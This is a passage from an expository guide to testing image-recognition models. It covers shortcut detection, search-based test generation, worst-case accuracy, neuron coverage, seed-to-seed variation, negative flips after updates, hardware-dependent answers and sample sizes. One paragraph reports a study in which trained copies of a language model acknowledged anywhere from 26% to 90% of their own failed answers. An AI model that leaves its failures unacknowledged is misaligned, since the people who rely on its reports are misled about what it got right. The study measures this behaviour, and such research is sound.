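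This produced 628 X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung, compared with 16 in the real test set. A classifier trained on the same collection was right on 93.3% of the ordinary test set but only 17.9% of the edited X-rays. In the other 82%, it reported a collapsed lung that the edit had removed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found the opposite error in a model that missed collapsed lungs when there was no drain.

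Pérez-García and colleagues also tested a COVID-19 classifier whose positive and negative training images came from different sources. They removed the signs of disease from the positive images and left the marks that identified the source. To check that the editing itself wasn't causing the classifiers' errors, they ran a second classifier for each task, trained on data less affected by the shortcut.

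| Classifier | Ordinary test set | Edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, shortcut available in training | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, also trained to outline drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, shortcut available in training | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, positives and negatives from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

If the edits had left the disease visible, the second classifiers should have failed too. Their results are strong evidence that the shortcuts caused most of the collapse, though an editing flaw might still affect one network and not another. The match between 74.4% and 76.0% offers limited reassurance, because the edited X-rays are all negative and a program that always answered "no COVID-19" would score 100% on them. Pérez-García and colleagues accept that nobody can completely rule out unwanted changes with a generative editor.

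RadEdit also requires someone to suspect beforehand that the drain is a problem and to have outlines of both the drain and the disease. It can measure a suspected weakness well, but it doesn't identify new ones.

### Finding failures with AdaVision

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaVision, a tool for testers who don't yet know which failures to look for. The tester guides its search for images in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned pictures from the web.

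The tester types a description, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision uses CLIP to find the pictures that best match it, then runs the model being tested on them. The tester marks some of the answers "pass" or "fail", or marks the picture off-topic. AdaVision then takes up to three of the relevant pictures, preferring failures, blends their embeddings with that of the description, and retrieves pictures whose embeddings are close to the result. If the detector missed two signs half covered in snow, the next batch will probably contain more snowy signs, and the tester can rename the topic "stop sign in snow". A small classifier learns from the tester's marks and moves likely failures to the top of the list, so the tester has fewer pictures to check.

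When a topic is exhausted, AdaVision uses the language model GPT-3 to suggest others. It prompts GPT-3 with requests such as "List some unusual varieties of stop sign" and with the topics that have produced the most failures so far. The tester ignores poor suggestions, so a few good ones are enough.

Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with a plain CLIP search in a study of 40 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen people tested an image classifier, 16 an object detector and eight a captioning model. Each person used both tools for 15 to 20 minutes each, in random order and on different categories. They found close to twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two distinct weaknesses with AdaVision, while only one did with the plain search.

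Some of these weaknesses were shortcuts. The ViT-H/14 classifier tended to label images containing a kitchen worktop "microwave" and images containing a witch's hat "cauldron". Google's commercial detector missed bicycles and stop signs partly covered in snow.

Because the same people used both tools, differences in skill can't explain the result. The plain search lacked the topic suggestions, the automatic sorting and the blended queries, so the study doesn't show which feature helped. In a separate test on 12 fixed topics, however, the blended queries alone found more failures than searching by description.

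### Comparing AdaVision with Domino

Domino groups the errors a model makes on an existing test set and needs no human tester. For six categories, Gao and colleagues took 30 topics from AdaVision and 30 from each of two versions of Domino. They retrieved new images for each topic description and counted how often the model failed on the first 50 that matched. Testing on new images guards against slices built on chance errors.

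| Source of the description | Failures, ViT-H/14 | Failures, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, captions from a template | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The testers had searched only for failures of ViT-H/14, so the high rate for ResNet-50 shows that the two networks share many of these weaknesses. The figures for Domino leave out descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the object, such as "a photo of setup by banana". These made up 62% of the template captions and 33% of the others.

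The comparison favours AdaVision in two ways. The new pictures came from the same collection and the same kind of search that AdaVision's users had just used, while Domino had started from ImageNet. Each Domino group was also judged by its caption, so a real weakness with a poor caption would not show up. The test is still fair for a developer who has to act on the descriptions, and AdaVision's descriptions were clearly better guides to where the models fail.

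Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 pictures, 20 from each AdaVision topic. Its accuracy on new pictures from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Training on 600 ordinary web pictures of the same objects raised accuracy on the topics to 82.5%, so more than half of the gain did not require searching for failures. The rest seems to come from choosing the pictures well. The AdaVision pictures also helped more on pictures from Google's image search, raising accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 82.9% for the ordinary ones.

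A model can also stop making one error by learning another, such as never answering "microwave". The researchers tested for this on 19 contrasting topics, including real microwaves in kitchens, and accuracy didn't fall.

LAION-5B is a poor source of X-rays or satellite images, and CLIP is less reliable on them and on complicated descriptions. A hospital could run the same loop on its own archive, but it would need a network that gives similar scans similar embeddings. In either case, the number of failures found can't be used to estimate how often the model fails, because the tool steers its search towards images the model gets wrong.

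### Searching for small changes with large effects

A search can also start from one image and look for changes that make the model fail. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, from September 2026, describes MetaVLM, a program that does this for underwater rubbish-collecting robots. Its metamorphic relations require the model to report the same contents after any of six mild changes to the image: rotating, zooming, raising the contrast, lowering the resolution, slanting and shifting. MetaVLM searches for which changes to combine and how strong to make each one.

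It has two objectives, which are to keep the total change small and to make the difference in the model's output large. The total change is

total change = sum over the changes used of |setting − neutral setting| / largest allowed deviation.

Rotation is limited to 5 degrees and shifting to 3% of the picture's width. Each change counts as a fraction of its limit, so a 3-degree rotation adds 0.6 and a 2% shift adds 0.67, for a total of 1.27. For a model that counts objects, a difference of d in one category adds d/(d + 1) to the output difference, so losing one fish from the count adds 0.5 and losing three adds 0.75.

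The two objectives conflict, so there is rarely a single best solution. MetaVLM uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate combinations, recombines and varies the better ones, and repeats. It returns the candidates that no other candidate beats on both objectives.

The researchers tested two open models, CLIP and BLIP, on 30 underwater photographs and compared MetaVLM's guided search with random choices. On a score that combines both objectives, MetaVLM did significantly better on 16 photographs and worse on one for CLIP. Its advantage was slight for BLIP, where it did better on 11 and worse on seven.

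It is less clear how many of the violations were real failures. For CLIP, the loosest rule counted a violation whenever a confidence score moved by one percentage point. Of MetaVLM's solutions with a single change, 73.3% met that rule, but none moved a score by five points. For BLIP, a change of one in the object count was a violation, and zooming alone produced 38.1% of the violations. But zooming in by 30% can push a fish out of the picture, in which case the count should change.

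### Changing the image and the question together

VLTest, from October 2026, puts more effort into checking that the right answer has stayed the same. Its AI judge rejected about a fifth of the apparent failures. Duan and colleagues built it mainly to find failures that appear only when both the image and the question change.

VLTest alters an image by converting it into a grid of codes from a fixed list of 8,192, replacing the most common codes with others, and turning the grid back into an image. It rewrites questions by paraphrasing them and swapping single words. It then tests the model on the original pair, the new image with the old question, the old image with the new question, and the new image with the new question. It reports a joint failure only if the model fails on the last pair and answers the other three correctly.

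In one example, the altered image shows doughnuts with slightly different shading, and the question changes from "What color are the donuts?" to "Which color do these donuts have?" The model answered "brown" to the original pair and when only the image or only the question changed, but "yellow" when both changed. Testing image and question changes separately would have missed this error.

Most such failures happen because two small effects add up. Suppose the right answer's score is 3 points ahead of the wrong one. The new image cuts the lead to 1 point, and so does the new question. If the effects simply add, the lead with both changes will be

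1 + 1 − 3 = −1,

and the model will choose the wrong answer. Duan and colleagues did this calculation for 84,768 joint failures. In 83.5% of them, the sum already predicted the error. In the other 16.5%, the image and the question interacted in a way that the separate tests did not predict. A team that records scores as well as answers could therefore find many joint failures by starting with cases where each change alone leaves only a narrow lead.

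In six task-specific models, VLTest found 91 to 197 joint failures per 1,000 combinations it tried. The range was 122 to 194 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now several generations old. Using only its image changes, VLTest found about twice as many confirmed failures as SINVAD, an older genetic search. VLTest makes hundreds of versions of each photograph, so many of these failures may reflect the same weakness.

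### An agent that tests its own hypotheses

In AdaVision, a person notices that the signs the model missed are snowy. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a system that automates this step by having a language model plan and run experiments on a vision model.

SAIA receives a vision model and a category, such as "vase". It can look up the pictures that score highest, generate new ones, edit them and read the scores. It might guess that the model relies on flowers, add and remove flowers in several pictures, and revise the guess. Once it settles on a description, a separate copy of its language model writes prompts for two groups of vases, some with flowers and some without. If the two groups' scores are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. It usually stops after two to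 four rounds.

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with a known dependence, such as a bird detector whose score drops when there is no beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better after each round, and better than descriptions from three methods without the final check. SAIA did worse on unlikely dependences, such as an apron detector that responds mainly to men, perhaps because the language model tends to guess common stereotypes first.

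SAIA also struggled when a model could rely on either of two attributes. It identified both attributes in only one of five such models, compared with four of five models that required both together (for example, a bench that was wooden and on a beach). It probably stopped looking once it had found an explanation that worked, which is a serious limitation for a tester who needs to know about every shortcut.

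In tests of models in real use, SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8, a detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Relying on classrooms may not be a fault, because little else in a picture shows that someone teaches. The pedestrian finding would matter a great deal to a carmaker, since people also cross elsewhere. But a lower detection score causes a missed pedestrian only if it falls below the cut-off. The generated pictures with crosswalks may also have shown the pedestrians more clearly. Removing the crosswalk from real photographs while leaving the person unchanged would test the claim directly.

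### How many generated images are invalid

A generated image is a bad test if it shows nothing recognisable or if it shows something other than its label. Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic checkers and 220 human assessors, in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. The automatic checkers accepted 84% of the images as valid for the task, but even valid images did not always keep the expected label. For example, a generator might turn a handwritten 3 into a clear 8, and the test would then count the correct answer as an error.

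Newer generators can also alter an image in a way that changes the right answer. In a sample of VLTest's altered images before filtering, 86.5% kept the right answer, according to its AI judge. The image filter kept 91% of the good images, and 95% of the images it kept were good.

Even when most generated images have the right label, mislabelled ones can make up a large share of the apparent failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated images are mislabelled and all 50 are counted as failures. If the model is right on 95% of the other 950, it makes about 48 real errors, so more than half of the apparent failures are mislabelled images. If it is right on 99%, it makes about ten real errors, and mislabelled images account for more than four fifths of the apparent failures. The raw failure count therefore becomes less informative as the model improves. A search that favours failures makes this worse,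 because it also favours mislabelled images. People should check a sample of the reported failures as well as a sample of all the generated images.

### Worst-case accuracy

The corruption tests described earlier measure average performance over a few types of damage. A worst-case test sets a limit on how much an image may change, then counts an image as correct only if the model gets it right under every change within that limit:

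worst-case accuracy = images the model gets right under every allowed change / all test images.

Worst-case accuracy is the model's accuracy when an opponent chooses the most harmful allowed change for each image. The following example shows how far it can differ from average accuracy across all allowed changes, using two invented models that are each tested on 100 photographs with 1,000 allowed changes per photograph.

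| | Where it fails | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | On 10 of the 1,000 changes to every photograph | 99% | 0% |
| Model F | On every change to 5 photographs, and never on the others | 95% | 95% |

Model E is better if changes occur at random, and model F is better if somebody is looking for a way to fool it. The same difference appears on a small scale in Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o with images shifted sideways. The share of images for which at least one shift changed the answer was more than twice the share of shifts that changed the answer.

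A tester can try every sideways shift up to 16 pixels, but there are far too many ways to change all the pixels slightly to try each one. Testers therefore use a search, often guided by how the model's score responds to each pixel. An image counts as wrong if the search finds even one harmful change. A search that finds none may have missed one, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a stronger search may lower it. A mathematical proof could show that no allowed change causes an error, but such proofs are difficult for large networks.

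The result also applies only to the chosen kind of change. A model that withstands every tiny pixel change may still fail in fog or miss a sign with a sticker on it. Duan and colleagues left attacks of this kind out of their comparison because they wanted varied test inputs with confirmed answers. Attacks are designed to succeed as often as possible within a limit, usually on the assumption that the right answer stays the same.

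Worst-case tests can matter even where an attack is unlikely. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an experiment on systems that estimate distance with two cameras. Such a system has to find the same point in both pictures, and repeated stripes make it easy to match the wrong ones. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system estimated that part of it was close enough to trigger a response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, said such patterns also occur naturally, for example on fences.

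The experiment shows that a harmful pattern exists, but not how often a car will encounter one. To estimate that, a team would need to drive past many ordinary fences and count the errors. Even a very rare error can matter in a product that processes enough images, since a camera running at 30 frames a second takes a million pictures in about nine hours.

### Neuron coverage

A team cannot tell from any of these searches when it has tested enough. Programmers often judge this by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run. A line that no test has run may contain an undetected fault. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost every image runs the same lines of code.

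*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its small units) that a set of test images activates. A neuron counts as activated if at least one image pushes its output above a chosen threshold. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the full test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. *DeepXplore* treats the remaining neurons like untested lines of code and searches for new images that activate them.

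*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) lists several finer measures of coverage that other researchers developed. One divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach, so a neuron no longer counts as fully tested after a single activation.

Coverage is a useful measure of completeness only if tests with higher coverage reveal more faults, and the evidence for that is poor. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main finding in its title. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), various studies found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of errors on natural images, but did find one when the test set included images altered to fool the network. Most early support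 for coverage came from such altered images, which may explain why it looked promising.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier comparison in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They confirmed that searching for images that increase neuron coverage was less effective than searching with the network's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the image. They also found that retraining with the gradient-based method did not fix the failures that the coverage searches found. Coverage may therefore still help to produce unusual test images, but high coverage does not show that testing is complete.

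A likely reason is that a neuron, unlike a line of code, has no separate function that a test could check. Photographs of a car in sunlight and a car in fog may activate the same neurons in different combinations, and the network may recognise the car only in sunlight. Testing the sunny photograph would already cover those neurons, so adding the foggy one would not raise the coverage.

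## Testing again after retraining, updates or a change of hardware

A test result applies to one trained model running on particular software and hardware. Retraining the model on new photographs, replacing it with a newer version or moving it to a different computer can change the predictions, even if accuracy on the held-out test set stays the same.

Training a model again with a different random seed produces a different model. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it determines the model's initial values and the order in which it receives the training images. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score similarly on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

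They illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate of β per day and stay infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow at a rate of

β − 1/D,

so early case counts reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 gives 0.25, and so does β = 0.35 with D = 10. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and 36% in the second. More early data of the same kind would not help anyone choose between them.

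Retraining with a new seed is unlikely to stop a model from relying on surgical ink, because that shortcut raises its held-out score. With underspecification, by contrast, some retrained copies may have a fault that others lack.

### Fifty copies of one network

To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images, then compared them on the harshest corruptions in ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet's photographs of objects in unusual positions. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network. These copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random seed and starting values for their final training on ImageNet.

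The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points in brackets.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

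The standard deviation of the scores was about 22 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images. Random, unrelated errors on 50,000 test images would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, so the copies must differ in how they handle pixelation. The standard deviation of 0.11 points on ordinary images could be due to chance alone.

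BiT was more accurate on every test. Its copies differed less on pixelated images but more on low-contrast images, so a larger network and more pretraining did not remove the variation between copies.

A copy's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to its stress-test scores. None of the correlations with ImageNet-C scores was clearly different from zero. For ObjectNet, the correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, which could be chance, and 0.47 for BiT. This is consistent with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found between old and new accuracy, because they compared models of widely varying accuracy. These copies were so close on ordinary images that their small differences could predict little.

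Models with similar average scores also gave different answers on many individual pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures, while two copies of BiT disagreed on 6% and 25%.

### Copies of eye and skin models

D'Amour and colleagues also made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the starting values for the last stage of training. They tested the copies on 287 photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. The area under the ROC curve varied more between copies on these photographs than on the 3,712 in the ordinary test set.

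A small test set produces a wider spread by chance. The researchers' test gave a p-value of 0.007. It allowed for uncertainty in each spread but may not have fully corrected for this widening. They also compared the predicted probabilities of two copies with how often patients had the disease. The results were similar for both copies on the four familiar cameras but differed on the new one. This suggests that the copies process the new camera's images differently, though two copies are too few to tell how common such differences are.

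For a model that names skin conditions, the researchers split the test set by skin type and again compared ten copies. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. They checked whether random groups of the same size would vary as much:

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the result for type IV looks unusual, and four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 11% of the time by chance. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. The results give a team reason to repeat the check on its own model, but they don't establish that the seed affects how fair a skin model is to patients.

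### Lucky seeds

A developer who trains several copies of a model may be tempted to release the one with the best held-out score. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a gap of about 0.5 points between the best and worst of 50 seeds for pretrained networks trained further on ImageNet.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) shows why choosing the training run with the top score achieves little. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their high scores came almost entirely from luck with particular images.

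He then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of images, by subtracting the variation due to the finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet pictures and 0.257 points for sketches of the same kinds of object. Choosing a copy by its stress-test score can therefore bring a real improvement that choosing by held-out accuracy can't. The team should still confirm the choice on fresh stress-test images, because part of the chosen copy's lead will be luck.

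The spread can be much larger when a test requires a mathematical proof that no small change to an image will alter the model's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and worst seeds.

### Later results on pretrained models

Further training can have unpredictable results even when it starts from a large pretrained network. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) describes two versions of CLIP trained further on ImageNet with different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. Their ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but their accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points.

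Further training can also undo the robustness gained from pretraining, as Andreassen and colleagues found. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) reports that further training raised one CLIP network's ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 80.7% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 58.4% to 52.8%. Accuracy rose on one of the five sets and fell on the other four.

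The closest recent repeat of D'Amour and colleagues' experiment uses language models. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained 20 copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The copies solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but acknowledged between 26% and 90% of their failures. Eight copies of a 32-billion-parameter model also varied widely in how often they acknowledged failures, though their success rates varied a lot too, from 30% to 62%.

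Feng and colleagues kept even the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of training examples. This would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the small rounding differences grew during training. Across six such set-ups, the share of acknowledged failures ranged from 19% to 85%.

Behaviour varied less between copies of the model when training specified it. Without a rule for when to use the phrase "Thanks for the question", the share of answers containing it ranged from 0% to 90% across copies. When a marker in each prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 copies followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A vision team could add training examples of the behaviour its stress tests require, but it would have to test whether this works for images.

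### One patient, several answers

Copies of a model with similar accuracy can still give different answers for the same image, which matters most to the people whose images are affected. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical image models in groups of 50, varying only the starting values of the last layer within each group. In their main experiments, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell models to 50% for one group of breast-ultrasound models.

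An image counts toward the 50% figure if even one copy's output differs from the others, so the figure doesn't mean that two copies would disagree on half the images. "Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weak guarantee when there are few test images. Accuracy in one breast-ultrasound group varied by up to 16 points.

Lockfisch and colleagues propose running several copies of a model, each trained with a different random seed, and sending a case to a doctor when too few agree. This catches answers that depend on the seed, but not mistakes that every copy makes. A larger network reduced disagreement where it was also more accurate, and otherwise made little difference.

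The variation also makes it harder to show that a new design is better than an old one. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical models whose scores vary by about one point from seed to seed. If each design is trained only once, a one-point lead is unreliable no matter how many images are in the test, because more images don't average out differences between training runs. The one-point estimate of seed variation may be too high, since it comes from studies with fewer than 200 test cases, where chance adds to the spread.

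### Counting negative flips

Software engineers rerun old tests after changing a program to check that everything still works, a practice called regression testing. For a vision model, the tester runs the old and new versions on the same images and compares their answers one by one. An image that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as

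negative flip rate = images that change from right to wrong / all test images.

Suppose a new version raises accuracy from 90% to 91% on 10,000 images:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,100 | 900 | 10,000 |

If a new model fixes 400 of the old model's 1,000 errors on a test set of 10,000 images but introduces 300 new ones, accuracy rises by one point even though 3% of the images go from right to wrong. A third of the new model's errors are ones that users of the old model never saw. If 100 of these new errors are among 500 night photographs and the new model fixes no errors there, accuracy on night photographs falls by 20 points.

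*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a paper on language models, divides instead by the number of questions the old model got right, which would make the rate in this example 300/9,000, or 3.3%. Its tests always take the model's most likely next word, so the flips are reproducible. When answers vary between runs, a tester needs to run each version several times to identify real flips.

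Unit-style tests need the same case-by-case comparison. Suppose the company with the stop-sign detector retrains it on pictures of signs with stickers. The detector's score on the sticker test rises from 81% to 96%, and it passes, but its score on darkened photographs falls from 98.8% to 96.2%, and it fails. The company should test both versions on the same 500 photographs. Replacing any in which the new detector misses the unaltered sign would discard negative flips.

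Retraining alone produces many flips. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% for replacing one with the other. Replacing AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced a rate of about 3%. A team that suspects that its new training data caused flips should first retrain the old version with another seed to see how many flips occur without new data.

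### Reducing flips

A team could avoid negative flips altogether by keeping the old model, but then it would fix nothing. Yan and colleagues looked for ways to keep the old model's correct answers without copying its mistakes. They retrained a network on the same ImageNet data and compared several methods:

| | Negative flip rate | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 6.44% | 30.29% |
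| More weight on images the old model got right | 5.72% | 29.34% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Groups of networks | 1.70% | 25.98% |

Focal distillation trains the new network to match the old one's scores, mainly on images the old one got right. It removed almost two thirds of the flips, the images that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong, with almost no loss of accuracy. It could also preserve the old network's shortcuts, such as recognising a collapsed lung by the chest drain, so a team that uses it should repeat the stress tests for known shortcuts.

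Averaging the scores of a group of networks worked even better, but both the old and the new version had to be groups, with about 16 times as many parameters as a single network. Giving more weight to images the old model got right was less dependable, and on iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, it raised the flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07%.

Flips are harder to prevent when an update adds categories, because the new ones compete with the old. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured a flip rate of 9.15% on ImageNet without any countermeasure, 7.55% with the same kind of focal distillation, and 6.02% with their own method. Their method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training, so the network must find stronger evidence for the old ones. The network also learns from both the old model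 and a separately trained new one. The version with the fewest flips had a slightly higher error rate over all categories, 34.12% compared with 32.88%. Another version had an error rate of 32.76% and a flip rate of 6.09%.

An update can also make a model more fragile without changing any of its answers on the original images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) uses the term "robustness negative flip" for a case where the old model withstood small harmful changes to an image but the new one doesn't. Teams therefore need to repeat stress tests as well as ordinary tests, and compare both sets of results image by image.

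### The same model on different hardware

A model's answers can change even if nobody retrains it. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Splitting a model across several graphics cards changes the order of additions, and changing the software that runs the model for users may change when numbers are rounded.

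These differences are usually tiny and change the answer only if two categories have almost equal scores or a score is very close to a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the stop-sign detector might report a confidence of 0.5001 on one computer and 0.4999 on another, and the car would respond to the sign only in the first case.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, searched for medical images that the same model labels differently when it is deployed differently. They ran each model on one graphics card with the common HuggingFace software, and on two or four cards with other serving software. Their program started with a real image and made small changes to the pixels until the single-card version was right and the multi-card version was wrong. In one example, the single-card version labelled an image "Abdominal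 CT Scan" and the multi-card version labelled it "Chest X-Ray".

They then found the layers where the numerical differences grew most and ran those layers with more precise numbers. The table gives some of the results on two cards, as the share of images for which the search succeeded.

| Model | Multi-card software | Original precision | Higher precision in selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DeepSpeed | 27% | 0% |
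| RCLIP | DeepSpeed | 41% | 1% |
| BLIP2 | vLLM | 98% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepSpeed | 33% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | vLLM | 93% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | vLLM | 81% | 17% |

Software seems to matter more than the number of cards. On two cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate rose from 33% with DeepSpeed to 93% with vLLM, while with vLLM on four cards it was 92%. The comparison with a single card changed both software and hardware, so the study can't show that the extra cards alone caused the disagreements.

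These figures also don't mean that a hospital would get different answers for 27% or 98% of its scans, because the search deliberately pushes each image towards a near-tie, where the smallest numerical difference can decide the answer. Wang and colleagues give no disagreement rate for unaltered images. They report that a text model's output differed on 25.5% of 48,622 ordinary exam questions and 45.8% of questions from another set, but these rates are a poor guide to image classifiers, because a text model writes one word after another and an early difference can change everything that follows.

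A team can measure how often the two set-ups disagree on ordinary images by running the same unaltered images through both. If 12 of 10,000 images get different answers, the rate is 0.12%, even if a search could find a harmful change for a quarter of the images. The team should also run each set-up twice to check whether its answers vary on the same equipment. A low rate would justify relying on most earlier results, but the team should still repeat its unit-style tests on the equipment it plans to use. It should record the model file, software versions, numerical precision and hardware with the results.

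## Sample sizes, pass marks and the decision to release

A model that gets 45 of 50 night photographs right has a measured accuracy of 90%, but another 50 photographs from the same camera might give 84% or 94%. Testers show this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in about 95% of tests. For this model, the interval is about 79% to 96%.

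Wilson's formula works well for small slices. If p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of images and z is 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a confidence interval of zero width when a model makes no errors. After 50 correct answers out of 50, this would wrongly imply that the model never fails.

| Images | Correct | 95% interval |
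|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 89.1% to 90.8% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many images. The hip-fracture model caught about 34 of 38 subtle fractures, which gives an interval of 76% to 96% for its detection rate. Its rate for all fractures, 98.1%, lies outside that range, so the weakness is probably real, but 38 cases are too few to show how large it is.

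### When a model makes no errors

If a model fails on a share f of images, its chance of getting n independent images all right is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Getting 300 images all right therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is under 1%, while supporting a claim of under 1 in 10,000 requires getting 30,000 images all right.

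With one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n; with two, to 6.3/n; and with three, to 7.8/n. In the stop-sign suite, the detector found 199 of 200 plain signs and so met its 99% pass mark. But one failure in 200 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.4%. To show that the detector finds at least 99% of such signs, the company would need to test about 300 signs with no failures, or about 475 with one failure.

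Small tests also reject good models. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 images without a failure. Even at 0.1%, it would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures passes more good models without passing more bad ones.

### Checking many slices

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about one in 20 slices where the model has no real problem, so a team that checks 100 such slices can expect about five false alarms. If the slices don't overlap, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

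The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of slices. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of all images and each slice has 50 images. Without the correction, a slice counts as weak if it has at least ten errors, and correcting for 100 slices raises that threshold to 14. This removes nearly all false alarms but also misses real weaknesses. A slice with a true error rate of 20% has a 56% chance of reaching ten errors and only an 11% chance of reaching 14.

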